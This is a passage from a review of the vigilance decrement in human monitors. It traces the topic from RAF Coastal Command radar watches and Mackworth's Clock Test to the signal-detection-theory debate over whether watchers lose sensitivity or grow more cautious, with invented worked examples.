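# Vigilance decrement in sensor operators, from wartime radar watch to drone surveillance

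## What vigilance is and how its decline is measured

A sensor operator steers a drone's cameras and watches the pictures they send back. A watch can last for hours, and for most of that time nothing on the display needs reporting. When a person leaves a compound or a car turns off a road, the operator has to notice it without warning. Radar operators on anti-submarine patrols in the Second World War had much the same job with a cruder display, on which a submarine appeared as a small blip.

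Sensor operators need vigilance, the ability to stay ready over a long period to detect and respond to rare, unpredictable signals. The longer people watch without a break, the fewer signals they detect and the more slowly they respond to the ones they do detect. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and have studied it since the Royal Air Force asked one of them, Norman Mackworth, why trained and motivated radar crews were missing German submarines. The decrement also concerns people who run air traffic control rooms, nuclear power stations and hospital wards, where staff watch instruments for events that seldom happen.

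Vigilance means monitoring for something in particular, so an operator can be wide awake and still fail at it. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, distinguish it from arousal, the body's general level of activation, and from alertness, a general readiness to react. Some writers use "vigilance" more loosely, for any kind of wakefulness.

### Signals, events and the size of the decline

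A critical signal is the event the operator is there to detect. It arrives among more numerous events that the operator must inspect and dismiss, such as radar echoes from the surface of the sea. The event rate is the number of events per minute that need inspection, critical or not. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research with tank crews in mind, reports that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately as the event rate rises, even when the proportion of critical signals stays constant. Laboratory tasks usually present events one by one, which makes them easy to count. Drone video is not divided into separate events, so anyone who applies laboratory event rates to it has to decide what counts as an event.

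The basic way to show the decrement is to plot detections against time on task, which is how long the operator has been watching without a break. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce curves from three laboratories that each presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from roughly 85% to 75%. In the other two, they fell from around 70% to a little above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

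Most of the decline usually comes early. According to the National Academies review, the decline in many tasks is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can appear within a few minutes. But these figures are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues caution that one person's record seldom follows the smooth group curve. A supervisor could not use that curve to predict the minute when a given operator will start to miss signals.

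### Time on task and sleepiness

The decrement is a decline with time on task, which is distinct from ordinary tiredness. Hours awake, time of day and length of shift also affect how well someone watches. But an operator who slept well and sat down at ten in the morning will often show the decrement by 10.40, after forty minutes on task.

The best evidence that rested people's performance declines over time comes from Lim, Ebstein and colleagues (2012), in *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue in the Psychomotor Vigilance Test*. They told volunteers to sleep more than seven hours on each of the two nights before testing, and excluded eleven who had not. The remaining 332 spent 20 minutes pressing a key as fast as they could whenever a counter appeared on a screen. Their responses were on average 14.2% slower in the last four minutes than in the first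 four. The person who declined most slowed by 101%, while 28 people (8.4%) showed no decline.

That experiment has two limits as evidence about sensor operators. The counter appeared every two to ten seconds, so the signals were frequent and easy to see, and the result concerns slower responses rather than missed signals. The volunteers also rated themselves sleepier afterwards (5.0 on a nine-point scale, up from 3.3), so watching can evidently make a rested person sleepy. The experiment does show that performance can fall even in people who arrive well rested.

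Evidence from rest breaks supports the same conclusion. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which observers monitored a clock-like dial while responding to flashes of light. With a 30-second break every five minutes, both the decline in detections and the slowing of responses were much smaller. A break that short does not make up for lost sleep, although it may rouse someone who is drowsy.

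Sleep loss makes performance worse. In a simulated radar task described in the National Academies review, detections fell from 100% to 70% as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. A well-designed study separates this drop in overall performance from the decline within a single watch, but according to the review, sleep loss can steepen that decline too. The body clock also affects performance. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance across Cognitive Domains, Individuals and Circadian Phase* (2012), sustained attention in volunteers who went without sleep was lowest in the morning, about eight hours after the evening rise in the hormone melatonin. An operator at the end of a night shift may already be at this low point when a new watch begins.

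Shift length is also distinct from time on task, the length of a single watch. The National Academies review cites a simulated workplace in which people worked 12-hour days for three days in a row but kept watch in four separate one-hour sessions, with data entry in between. They still reported growing drowsiness and strain over the day and over the three days, so limiting each watch to an hour addresses only part of the problem.

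### Hits, false alarms and caution

An operator's detections may fall because she no longer sees the signals as well, or because she sees them but holds back from reporting them. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made under uncertainty, provides a way to distinguish the two causes.

Every event gives the observer some evidence that a signal is present. Critical signals produce more evidence on average than other events, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. The observer reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold called the response criterion. Reporting a real signal is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. When there is no signal, reporting one is a false alarm, and not reporting one is a correct rejection.

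Two proportions summarise all four. The hit rate, H, is the share of critical signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other events that the observer wrongly reports as signals. From these come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion to a standard normal score, which is the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.02) is about −2.05.

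The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is sensitivity. It is the distance between the averages of the two bell curves, in standard deviations (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). A value of 0 means that the observer cannot tell signals from other events. The second measure, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the point where the curves cross. At c = 0 the observer favors neither response, and the higher c is, the more evidence she requires before reporting a signal.

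In an invented example, an operator early in a watch reports 84% of critical signals and wrongly reports 2% of other events, so d′ ≈ 0.994 + 2.054 ≈ 3.05 and c ≈ 0.53. An hour later she reports 73% of signals and 1% of other events, which gives d′ ≈ 2.94 and c ≈ 0.86. Her sensitivity has barely changed, but she has become more cautious about reporting signals, so both her hits and her false alarms have fallen.

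The same fall in hits could have had other causes. If only her sensitivity had dropped and her criterion had stayed the same, false alarms would have risen. If she had stopped processing the display for about 13% of the time, in short lapses, her hits and false alarms would have fallen in equal proportion. The table shows both cases, also with invented figures.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
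| Early in the watch | 0.84 | 0.02 | 3.05 | 0.53 |
| Later, mainly more cautious | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.94 | 0.86 |
| Later, only less sensitive | 0.73 | 0.047 | 2.28 | 0.53 |
| Later, only lapses | 0.73 | 0.017 | 2.72 | 0.75 |

The three later rows would look the same on a chart of detections alone. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticize much of the research on this ground in *Beyond detection rate*, arguing that a single success-or-failure score cannot identify which process has changed. Response times do not help much, since both a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion should lengthen them. The last row also shows a limit of the two formulas. Lapses do not change sensitivity or criterion while the operator is attending, yet the formulas give different values for both.

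The choice of remedy depends on which row is correct. Factory inspectors also find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a change in criterion. Remedies for a changed criterion would not work for an inspector who could no longer tell good items from bad.

Nor is caution always a fault. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review for the US research organisation MITRE, gives the standard formula for the best criterion. It uses an older measure, β, which is the height of the signal curve at the criterion divided by the height of the other curve (and equals e raised to the power c × d′):

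best β = [P(noise) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The best criterion becomes stricter as signals become rarer. Suppose the invented operator faces 50 other events for every critical signal, and her β is about 5 early on and about 12 later. For both criteria to be the best available, detecting a signal rather than missing it would have to matter ten times as much as correctly rejecting another event rather than raising a false alarm at the start, but only about four times as much later. Whether that shift is sensible or dangerous depends on the consequences of a missed signal, and it would be hard to defend for a crew hunting submarines or guarding a convoy.

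The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that simple yes-or-no reports give no means of checking this. A more common problem is that watchers make very few false alarms, so a difference of one can change whether sensitivity appears to have risen or fallen. If the later part of the invented watch contained 300 events other than signals, the 1% rate would mean three false alarms. With two instead of three, d′ would be 3.09, a little higher than at the start of the watch. With four, it would be 2.83.

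If an observer makes no false alarms, the sensitivity measure d′ becomes infinite. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* gives the conventional correction of replacing the zero rate with 1/N, where N is the number of events used to calculate the rate. This allows d′ to be calculated but adds no information about the observer. Such small false-alarm counts are one reason researchers have argued since 1961 over whether sensitivity really declines during a watch.

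### Watching a machine that does the work

Many operators now watch an automated system as well as the world outside. In supervisory control, automation does the task while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Software may hold a drone in its orbit, keep the camera on a moving car or flag possible targets. The critical signal is then often a failure of the automation, such as a lost track or a wrong flag. Such failures are rare in a reliable system, so the operator can still have a vigilance task even when software does the detecting.

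Automation also adds a new event, the handback, when it returns control to the operator, with or without warning. Takeover time is the interval from the handback, or from the alert announcing it, to the operator's first effective control action. In that time, the operator may have to work out where the aircraft is, what the software was doing and what has gone wrong.

How long that takes may depend on her state just before. An operator who has merely become cautious has still been following the display and probably knows where the car is. An operator whose attention has lapsed would have to find it first. Both could have the same hit rate of 0.73, so a record of detections during the quiet period may be a poor guide to how either will cope. Direct evidence was scarce for a long time. The National Academies review found very little research on how a long, uneventful watch affects performance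 when the workload suddenly jumps.

Expectations about the handback also depend on why the decrement happens. One explanation, resource depletion, is that watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the operator can restore it. Another, mind-wandering, is that the operator's attention moves from the task to unrelated thoughts.

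## Radar watches and Mackworth's experiments, 1943 to 1950

After Germany captured the French Atlantic ports in 1940, its U-boats crossed the Bay of Biscay on their way to and from attacks on convoys. The Bay was within range of RAF Coastal Command aircraft based in Britain. U-boats avoiding air attack stayed underwater by day and surfaced at night to recharge their batteries, so Coastal Command had to find them in the dark. Its aircraft carried air-to-surface-vessel (ASV) radar, and a crew member watched the display for echoes.

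Very few of those echoes came from submarines. Lovell (1945), in *The Radar Battle of the Bay of Biscay*, dates the first patrol with a new set, ASV Mark III, to 1 March 1943. The set first detected a submarine on 17 March, 9 miles away. Twelve sets had reached the aircraft's base in Devon by the end of February, and Mark III sets produced 13 sightings in March and 24 in April. With roughly one sighting per set in the first month, an operator could easily fly several patrols without seeing a U-boat.

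The echo was also hard to recognise. According to the encyclopedia article *ASV Mark III radar*, a submarine appeared as an arc at least 10 degrees wide, which at 9 miles covers about a mile and a half of sea. Other large objects at the same range produced similar arcs that could overlap the submarine's, and in moderate or rough seas echoes from nearby waves could hide it.

An operator who overlooked a new echo might still notice it later, but each minute of delay left the crew less time to prepare an attack. At an assumed 150 miles an hour, an aircraft heading straight for a submarine 9 miles away would reach it in just over three and a half minutes. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), records that some operators spotted echoes late and some never spotted them.

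Coastal Command's poor results had other causes besides its radar operators, although later accounts, including the National Academies review, often blame the operators alone for the missed submarines. In the autumn of 1942, U-boats began using receivers that picked up the older radar's transmissions, which gave them time to dive. One squadron of Whitley bombers had radar sets so much worse than other squadrons' that Coastal Command withdrew it for re-equipment. Many crews also flew too high, believing that height extended the radar's range. With the older sets, they gained little by flying above 2,000 feet, because echoes from the sea spread further across the display as the aircraft climbed.

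Scientists in Coastal Command's Operational Research Section discovered much of this by analysing the records of real patrols. They also found that aircraft with large crews detected more targets than those with small crews. One likely reason is that a large crew could change the radar operator more often.

Psychologists studied how often radar operators should be relieved. In 1943 two of them at Cambridge, Kenneth Craik and Norman Mackworth, sent Coastal Command an unpublished report, *Preliminary Notes on the Optimum Length of ASV Mark III Watch*. The same year R. W. Ditchburn wrote a report for the Admiralty on what made lookouts efficient. In 1944 I. H. Anderson reported to the US Office of Scientific Research and Development on radar operator fatigue, covering both the length of a single spell at the display and the effect of repeated spells.

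### The Clock Test

Patrol records could not settle the question, because nobody knew how many submarines an operator had failed to see. Mackworth needed a task in which he controlled every signal. He devised the Clock Test, described it in an unpublished report in 1944, and published his results in 1948 as *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*.

Shalev (2022) describes the procedure in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface. It jumped forward the same distance once a second, but on rare occasions it jumped twice as far. Participants pressed a button when they saw this double jump, which was the critical signal. The surface had no scale, so they had to judge the length of each jump by eye.

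Mackworth tested British military personnel. Some watched for an hour and some for two hours without a break. At one jump a second, the two-hour watch had about 7,200 jumps. Others watched for two half-hours separated by a half-hour's rest. Two other groups had something else to attend to during a two-hour watch.

Accounts differ about how often the double jumps came. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, while another account gives 12 in each half-hour. The two agree if Mackworth fitted all 12 into 20 minutes of each half-hour and had none in the other ten. A third version, 12 every 30 seconds, is almost certainly a slip for 30 minutes, because it would make two in every five jumps a signal, which is too many to be called rare. At 12 per half-hour, about one jump in 150 was a signal.

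Participants missed more double jumps after the first half-hour and did not recover as the watch went on. Shalev calls the decline drastic. The National Academies review reports a decline of about 10% after 30 minutes and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours, while other accounts put the initial decline at 10 to 15%. Some of the difference may come from how the decline is calculated, since a fall from 85% to 75% is ten percentage points but 12% of the starting level.

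With 12 signals in each half-hour, a loss of ten percentage points means that each person missed about one more signal per half-hour than at the start. This loss was small, but for a radar operator who might meet one U-boat in a month, a lower chance of noticing a single signal could waste many hours of flying.

It is hard to tell from the half-hour figures when the decline began. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies that used simple visual signals, and complained that researchers averaged their results over 10, 20 or 30 minutes even though most of the loss happens in the first 30. If detections start to slip after five minutes, the average for the first half-hour already includes part of the loss, and comparing it with the second half-hour understates the decline. The Clock Test therefore doesn't establish that people watch well for 30 minutes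 before they start to fail.

Teichner also suspected that eye fatigue caused some of the decline. In the studies he compared, detection declined little when the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, and essentially all of that decline occurred within about 35 minutes. Detection declined more when people had to follow something that moved or changed, and he attributed the difference to eye fatigue. Mackworth's pointer moved every second for up to two hours, so on this view his test exaggerated how much of the decline was due to attention.

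Mackworth brought his work together in a 156-page report, *Researches on the measurement of human performance* (1950). His programme also included a listening task and a simulated radar display, which was closer to the operators' real job. In later research reviewed by the National Academies, people generally detected sounds more reliably than visual signals over a long watch, and their performance was steadier. But when experimenters arranged a visual display so that people could not look away from it, they did about as well as listeners. Some visual signals may therefore be missed because the observer is looking elsewhere, which an operator in a cramped aircraft could easily do.

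Mackworth's detection rates also do not show whether his participants became less sensitive to signals or more cautious about reporting them. Researchers began to argue about this question in 1961.

### What restored detection

Rest worked best. People who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour then did as well as they had at the start. Two operators taking turns might therefore have maintained that performance. But Mackworth's schedule had only one break, and a night patrol could need many changes of operator. In the simulated workplace described earlier, people who watched in separate one-hour sessions still grew drowsier over a 12-hour day, so a half-hour's rest would probably help an operator less at the end of a long flight.

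A telephone call also helped. One of the two-hour groups watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detections then rose sharply. This result counts against tired eyes as the whole explanation, because the message did not rest their eyes. An hour into the watch, participants could still recover at least some of their lost performance immediately.

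The ringing of the telephone may have roused them, the encouragement may have motivated them, or the break in the monotony may have been enough by itself. Mackworth's single message combined all three, so it is hard to tell which mattered. People who were waiting for the telephone call also did worse overall than people who had only the clock to watch. An officer using this remedy on patrol would therefore have done better to call without telling the operator to expect it.

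Mackworth gave another group a second display, on which an aircraft appeared to enter a danger zone after an hour. He had told them to be especially alert during that time and to expect more signals. They detected no more signals than people who had not been warned. Shalev concludes that making people more aware of a task's aims does not prevent the decrement, but one experiment is weak support for such a general claim. Watching the second display was also extra work, which may have cancelled any benefit from the warning. Still, commanders have reason to doubt that a briefing about a dangerous stretch of sea will keep an operator alert an hour into the watch.

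Mackworth found two other remedies. People detected more signals when he gave them feedback on their performance, and amphetamine, a stimulant, improved detection for a short time. The amphetamine result does not prove that low arousal caused the decline, because the drug might have improved performance whatever the cause.

Feedback would have been hard to provide over the Bay of Biscay. Mackworth could tell a laboratory participant about a miss because he knew when every double jump occurred, but nobody in an aircraft could tell an operator about a U-boat that the whole crew had failed to notice. Even an echo that the operator did report might teach him little, because, according to the Air Ministry history, when a contact disappeared from the screen the cause might be a diving U-boat, another aircraft or fish.

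### Mackworth's explanation: inhibition and extinction

Mackworth took his explanation from research on conditioning, in which animals and people learn to respond to a signal. A dog that always gets food after a bell begins to salivate when it hears the bell. If the bell keeps ringing and no food comes, the dog salivates less and less, and eventually stops. Psychologists call this fading extinction. After a rest the response partly returns, so the dog has not forgotten what it learned. Many researchers therefore believed that something was holding the response back, which they called inhibition.

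According to Teichner, Mackworth relied particularly on the American psychologist Clark Hull's idea that every response leaves behind a resistance to making it again. Hull called this resistance reactive inhibition. It builds up while a person or animal keeps responding and wears off with rest.

In the Clock Test, the learned response was to press the button after a double jump. During an ordinary watch nobody told the participants whether they had pressed correctly, so their responses went unrewarded, like the dog's, and began to fade. A half-hour break gave the inhibition time to wear off, and feedback supplied the missing reward. The telephone message also fits this account, because a sudden, unrelated event can briefly bring back a response that extinction has suppressed, just as an unexpected noise can make a dog that has stopped salivating to the bell start again.

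The theory explains the remedies well but the shape of the decline less well. Extinction should continue as long as responses go unrewarded, until the person hardly responds at all. The performance of Mackworth's participants fell mostly early on and then declined only slowly, and after two hours they were still detecting many of the double jumps.

A second difficulty is that, according to the National Academies review, people detect a larger share of signals, and detect them sooner, when signals come more often. Reactive inhibition should build up faster in that case and make detection worse, because each detected signal calls for another button press.

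A defender of the theory could answer that the inhibited response is looking, and that people look at every jump of the pointer whether or not they press the button. The effect of event rate gives this some support, since detections tend to decline more steeply when there are more events per minute to inspect. But if the response is looking rather than pressing, it is less clear what counts as a reward, and the comparison with the dog is less close.

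By 1972, psychologists had applied most of the major theories of the previous 25 years to the decrement. All of them could explain it, which Teichner took as a sign of how little anyone understood about what happens during a watch.

### What the RAF changed

Early in 1944 the Operational Research Section used patrol records to find out whether watches were too long. It could not count the U-boats that operators had missed, so it compared the timing of contacts with the lengths of the watches. Suppose, for example, that every watch lasted at least half an hour but only 40 in 100 lasted as long as 70 minutes. If operators stayed equally efficient, the 70th minute should produce 40% as many contacts as an early minute, because fewer people were still watching. Fewer contacts than that would suggest that the remaining operators had become less efficient.

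The Section found that efficiency rose for about the first 15 minutes, then fell rapidly, and stayed low after about 40 minutes. The decline, measured in trained crews on real patrols, broadly agrees with the laboratory results. The early rise is less familiar, and may have occurred because new operators needed time to adjust to the display and the state of the sea. A laboratory average over the first half-hour would hide any such rise.

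Patrol records may make the decline in detection during a watch look steeper than it was. The Section already knew that small crews picked up fewer targets, and these crews probably kept longer watches because they had fewer people to share the work. Contacts late in a watch would then come disproportionately from crews that did worse anyway. The Clock Test avoids this problem, and the Cambridge psychologists independently reached the same recommendation that no watch should last more than half an hour.

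Coastal Command accepted the evidence but, instead of adopting the half-hour limit, introduced a drill for changing radar operators every 45 minutes. According to the Air Ministry history, the average watch had previously lasted well over an hour. The new limit was a clear improvement, though by the Section's figures the last five minutes of each watch still fell in the period of low efficiency.

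Under *Coastal Command Tactical Instruction 41*, an order to aircrews transcribed online by k9kiwi, a watch at the radar display should "when possible" last no more than 45 minutes, and the operator should then spend at least an hour on other duties. The stated reason is eye fatigue. Crews were to change visual lookouts every half-hour whenever they could.

The order also required a continuous radar watch by day and night. Two operators could not have kept to that rota, because the first would have rested for only 45 minutes by the time the second finished. The crew therefore needed a third. But three operators could also have worked half-hour turns with an hour off between them, so a shortage of operators does not obviously explain why Coastal Command chose the longer limit. It may have wanted fewer changeovers. If each new operator needed a quarter of an hour to reach full efficiency, shorter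 turns would have meant more time spent settling in.

The transcription has no date, but its contents suggest the summer of 1943 or later. It describes a 100-foot spacing between depth charges as well proven, and Coastal Command had accepted that spacing only in March 1943. It also includes a warning that U-boats have orders to stay on the surface and fight back, a tactic that the Air Ministry history describes in its account of midsummer 1943. If the instruction dates from that summer, Coastal Command was already recommending a 45-minute limit before the Section analysed watch lengths in 1944. Craik and Mackworth's preliminary report might then have been the source of that limit, and the 1944 analysis might have led to loose advice becoming a regular drill.

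Some later accounts differ from these records. One describes radar operators working eight-hour shifts, while the Air Ministry history gives an average watch of well over an hour. However, an operator could have taken several watches during a long shift. Coastal Command changed its practice during the war, based on the Section's analysis and unpublished work from Cambridge, so the famous 1948 paper did not prompt the change.

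Lovell credits the new radar with winning the battle in the Bay, so the victory should not be credited to shorter watches. Night attacks by aircraft using the radar frightened U-boats into surfacing by day, when aircraft made nearly 100 sightings in May 1943. On 5 August the U-boats went back to crossing under water by day, and in October 70 of them crossed the Bay with the loss of one. If the 45-minute drill began in 1944, operators by then had far fewer U-boats to find, so comparing sightings before and after would be a poor measure of how much the drill helped them.

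## What declines during a watch: the dispute since 1961

Mackworth's count of missed double jumps could not show whether people had lost sensitivity, become more cautious or stopped watching the clock. Psychologists have argued about this since 1961, when Donald Broadbent spoke at a symposium on vigilance funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Broadbent had succeeded Mackworth as director of the Applied Psychology Research Unit in Cambridge. In its *Progress Report 1954-1960*, the unit had predicted that mathematical theories of decision would become more important in explaining how people select certain stimuli from their surroundings.

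### Broadbent's argument from false alarms

Until then, most researchers had given false alarms little attention because they considered them guesses. On this view, an observer either detects a signal or does not, and sometimes presses the button at random. The false-alarm rate shows how often she guesses, so a researcher can use it to subtract the lucky guesses from her hits. Klein and Feltmate, who trace the dispute in *The vigilance decrement*, quote Broadbent admitting that he had believed this himself.

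He changed his mind partly because his colleague W. P. Colquhoun had noticed that false alarms and detections sometimes rose and fell together, and the Royal Navy had similar results. This pattern is hard to explain on the guessing view. The invented operator from earlier begins her watch with 84% hits and 2% false alarms. If her false alarms were only guesses, halving them would lower her hit rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, because few of her hits were lucky guesses. In signal detection theory, the same criterion governs both kinds of report, so if she halved her false alarms purely by becoming more cautious, her hit rate would fall to about 76.5%.

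Someone in the audience then described observers who made fewer false alarms and more correct detections after a day's practice, and suggested that their criteria had become stricter. Broadbent disagreed and drew the two bell curves on a blackboard. A stricter criterion reduces hits as well as false alarms. For hits to rise while false alarms fall, the curves must move apart, which means sensitivity has improved. He suspected that the decline during a watch and the recovery after a rest came from changes in the criterion instead.

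### Opposite results in 1963

In 1963, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published their experiments with sounds and lights, and concluded that observers became more cautious as the watch went on. But Klein and Feltmate point out that the participants' detections did not decline, so the study is limited as evidence about the vigilance decrement.

The same year, Jane Mackworth, who had also worked at the Cambridge unit, and M. M. Taylor reported the opposite. They used a clock whose hand moved steadily instead of jumping, and the signal was a brief pause. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even when observers knew how the signals were distributed in time. It also fell in a forced-choice version, where observers had to choose between alternatives instead of deciding whether to report anything, so caution could not have lowered their scores.

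But forced choice does not rule out inattention. Someone who looks away during a brief pause will miss it and then have to guess. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised this possibility in another 1963 paper, which emphasised the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display at all. By attending, they meant where people pointed their head and eyes, but they noted that detections also decline in listening tasks, where looking away makes no difference.

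Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. Observers saw a flash every 3.5 seconds and had to detect the slightly brighter ones. After each flash, they answered yes or no and said whether they were sure. These ratings gave hit and false-alarm rates at several levels of strictness, so the estimate of sensitivity did not depend on a single pair of rates. Broadbent and Gregory again found no decline in sensitivity. They suggested that it might decline only in tasks that need difficult sensory adjustments, but Klein and Feltmate think this unlikely because Mackworth and Taylor had found a decline in both easy and hard versions of their task.

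In 1965 Jane Mackworth had observers watch a series of flashes for brighter ones, and found that their sensitivity fell when the other flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared a clock hand that moved steadily with the jumping kind that Norman Mackworth had used, and sensitivity fell only with the steady one. If this also held for his wartime experiments, the decline he found, the most famous in the field, was not a loss of sensitivity.

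By 1970 more studies supported Broadbent than contradicted him. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, and Alfred Kristofferson reviewed more than ten studies that found no loss of sensitivity. Much of the evidence for a loss came from five studies by Mackworth or Taylor that used the steadily moving clock. In 1977 Swets reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory, around half of them industrial. He concluded that observers consistently became stricter over time about reporting a signal, and that this often explained the whole decline in detections. When the loss of sensitivity was statistically significant, it was about 20%.

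### Learning that signals are rare

None of this explained why observers would become more cautious. One possible reason is that they learn how rare signals are. Alan Baddeley and Colquhoun tested the effect of signal frequency in 1969 by showing people a row of six disks every two seconds. The signal was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Signals made up 2% of the rows for some observers, or about one every 100 seconds, and as many as 36% for others, or about 11 a minute.

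Observers who were shown more signals had more hits and more false alarms, so they were less cautious. (Klein and Feltmate describe the opposite effect on the criterion, but the hit and false-alarm rates contradict this.) As time passed, hits and false alarms both tended to fall. The criterion became somewhat stricter, especially when signals were rare, while sensitivity did not change.

Angus Craig developed this into an explanation called probability matching. He argued that observers adjust how often they report a signal until it matches how often signals occur. James Deese had proposed in 1955 that a watcher continually averages past events to predict the next ones. If people begin a watch by overestimating the number of signals, they will report too many at first and then cut back. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this pattern.

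The invented operator's reports also move toward one per signal. Suppose again that she faces 50 other events for every critical signal. Early in the watch, with 84% hits and 2% false alarms, she makes 0.84 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.84 reports per signal. Later, with 73% hits and 1% false alarms, she makes 1.23. If her sensitivity stayed at its starting value, she would reach one report per signal at about 70% hits and 0.6% false alarms, and would then have no reason to become stricter. Probability matching therefore predicts a decline that starts early and levels off, a pattern that Mackworth's theory of extinction did not easily explain.

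The account also suggests that experimenters may cause some of the decrement. Participants often practise with frequent signals to learn the task quickly, and may then expect as many during the watch. An experienced radar operator who knew that U-boats were rare would have had less to learn. In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) report that Craig regarded probability matching as an unfortunate by-product of poor training. They doubt that it is typical of vigilance tasks.

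Practice with rarer signals is not necessarily better training. The National Academies review cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals in the test were rare. Operators who correctly expect signals to be rare can be too reluctant to report them if missing a signal is much worse than raising a false alarm.

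Probability matching is less able to explain recovery after rest. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, but a break should not make people forget how rare the signals were. Perhaps they returned to their original expectations after the break, or perhaps something other than their expectations had changed during the watch.

### Comparisons held in memory

Raja Parasuraman looked for a rule to predict when sensitivity falls. With Roy Davies, he had sorted earlier experiments by the kind of judgement they required. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs is on display at once, as when one disk in a row is larger than its neighbours. In a successive task, the observer compares each event with a standard held in memory, as when a flash is slightly brighter than usual. Sensitivity had fallen only in successive tasks with a high event rate, and only in some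 of those.

He tested the rule in 1979 with sounds played either 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a short burst of noise, and the signal was a burst with a tone inside it. In the successive task, each sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so they made up the same proportion of the sounds. Participants rated their confidence after every sound during three 15-minute blocks.

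Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, as they would if the observers became more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the fast successive task. A second experiment, with pairs of flashing lights, gave a similar result. Sensitivity fell when both lights in a pair dimmed slightly and the observers had to remember the normal brightness. It did not fall when one light was dimmer than the other or when a small circle appeared in one of them.

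The rule fits several earlier results. Swets put the boundary at one event every 2.5 seconds, or 24 a minute. Baddeley and Colquhoun's disks came faster than that, but observers did not have to compare them with a remembered standard. Detecting Broadbent and Gregory's brighter flashes did require a remembered standard, but the flashes came only about 17 times a minute. Norman Mackworth's clock had 60 jumps a minute and no scale, so the rule would allow a loss of sensitivity, although Jane Mackworth found none with a jumping clock.

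The rule may work for a reason other than memory. Klein and Feltmate suggest that people may respond less and less to a repeated event. When the signal is a slightly louder tone, it closely resembles the tones before it, so the response to it would weaken too. A tone inside a burst of noise is a different kind of sound, so the response to it might not weaken.

### The 1995 meta-analysis

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues challenged the rule by combining 42 studies, published between 1980 and 1992, that covered 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, then divided the difference by a measure of the statistical error in the effect of time. A positive number meant that sensitivity had fallen.

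The mean was 0.73 and the median 0.55, partly because a few very large effects, including one near 5, raised the mean. These figures are not changes in d′ itself. But the great majority of the 138 conditions had positive values, including many that Parasuraman's rule would have excluded. See and colleagues concluded that a genuine loss of discrimination was much more common than researchers had believed.

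They also separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from cognitive ones, such as finding a particular digit. In successive sensory tasks, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, much as Parasuraman would have expected. But it also rose with event rate in simultaneous cognitive tasks, to about 0.5. In successive cognitive tasks and simultaneous sensory tasks, the predicted loss became slightly smaller as events came faster. These results suggest that event rate and memory both matter but don't combine in a simple way.

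A later experiment raises doubts about how much memory contributes to the decline. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, compared successive and simultaneous judgements in 57 students, who spent 40 minutes looking for critical pairs of letters. They first adjusted the display time for each person; it averaged 556 milliseconds in the successive task and 522 in the simultaneous one. Accuracy then declined by about the same amount in both.

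When Gartenberg and colleagues counted any response slower than 1.5 seconds as a miss, a common practice in such experiments, people in the successive task did worse overall. They needed more time to consult their memory, so some of their correct answers came too late to count. Their accuracy did not decline more steeply than in the other task, although a small difference could easily have gone undetected with fewer than 30 people in each group. Some of the older differences between the two kinds of task may therefore reflect how long people had to answer.

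### When false alarms cannot fall any further

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek questioned whether the sensitivity losses were real. They argued that modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms. When an observer becomes more cautious, both hits and false alarms should fall. But if false alarms are already close to zero, only hits can fall much, and the calculated sensitivity, d′, drops even if the observer's actual sensitivity has not changed.

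Suppose the invented operator faces 50 non-signal events in each half of a watch and makes no false alarms, while her hit rate falls from 84% to 73%. Researchers often count zero false alarms as half of one, rather than the whole one in the correction described earlier, so the estimated false-alarm rate, F, is 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01 in both halves. Calculated d′ falls from 3.32 to 2.94. But her true false-alarm rate might have dropped from 0.1% to about 0.03%, a change too small to detect with 50 events per half. In that case, her sensitivity would have stayed at about 4.08 and only her caution would have changed.

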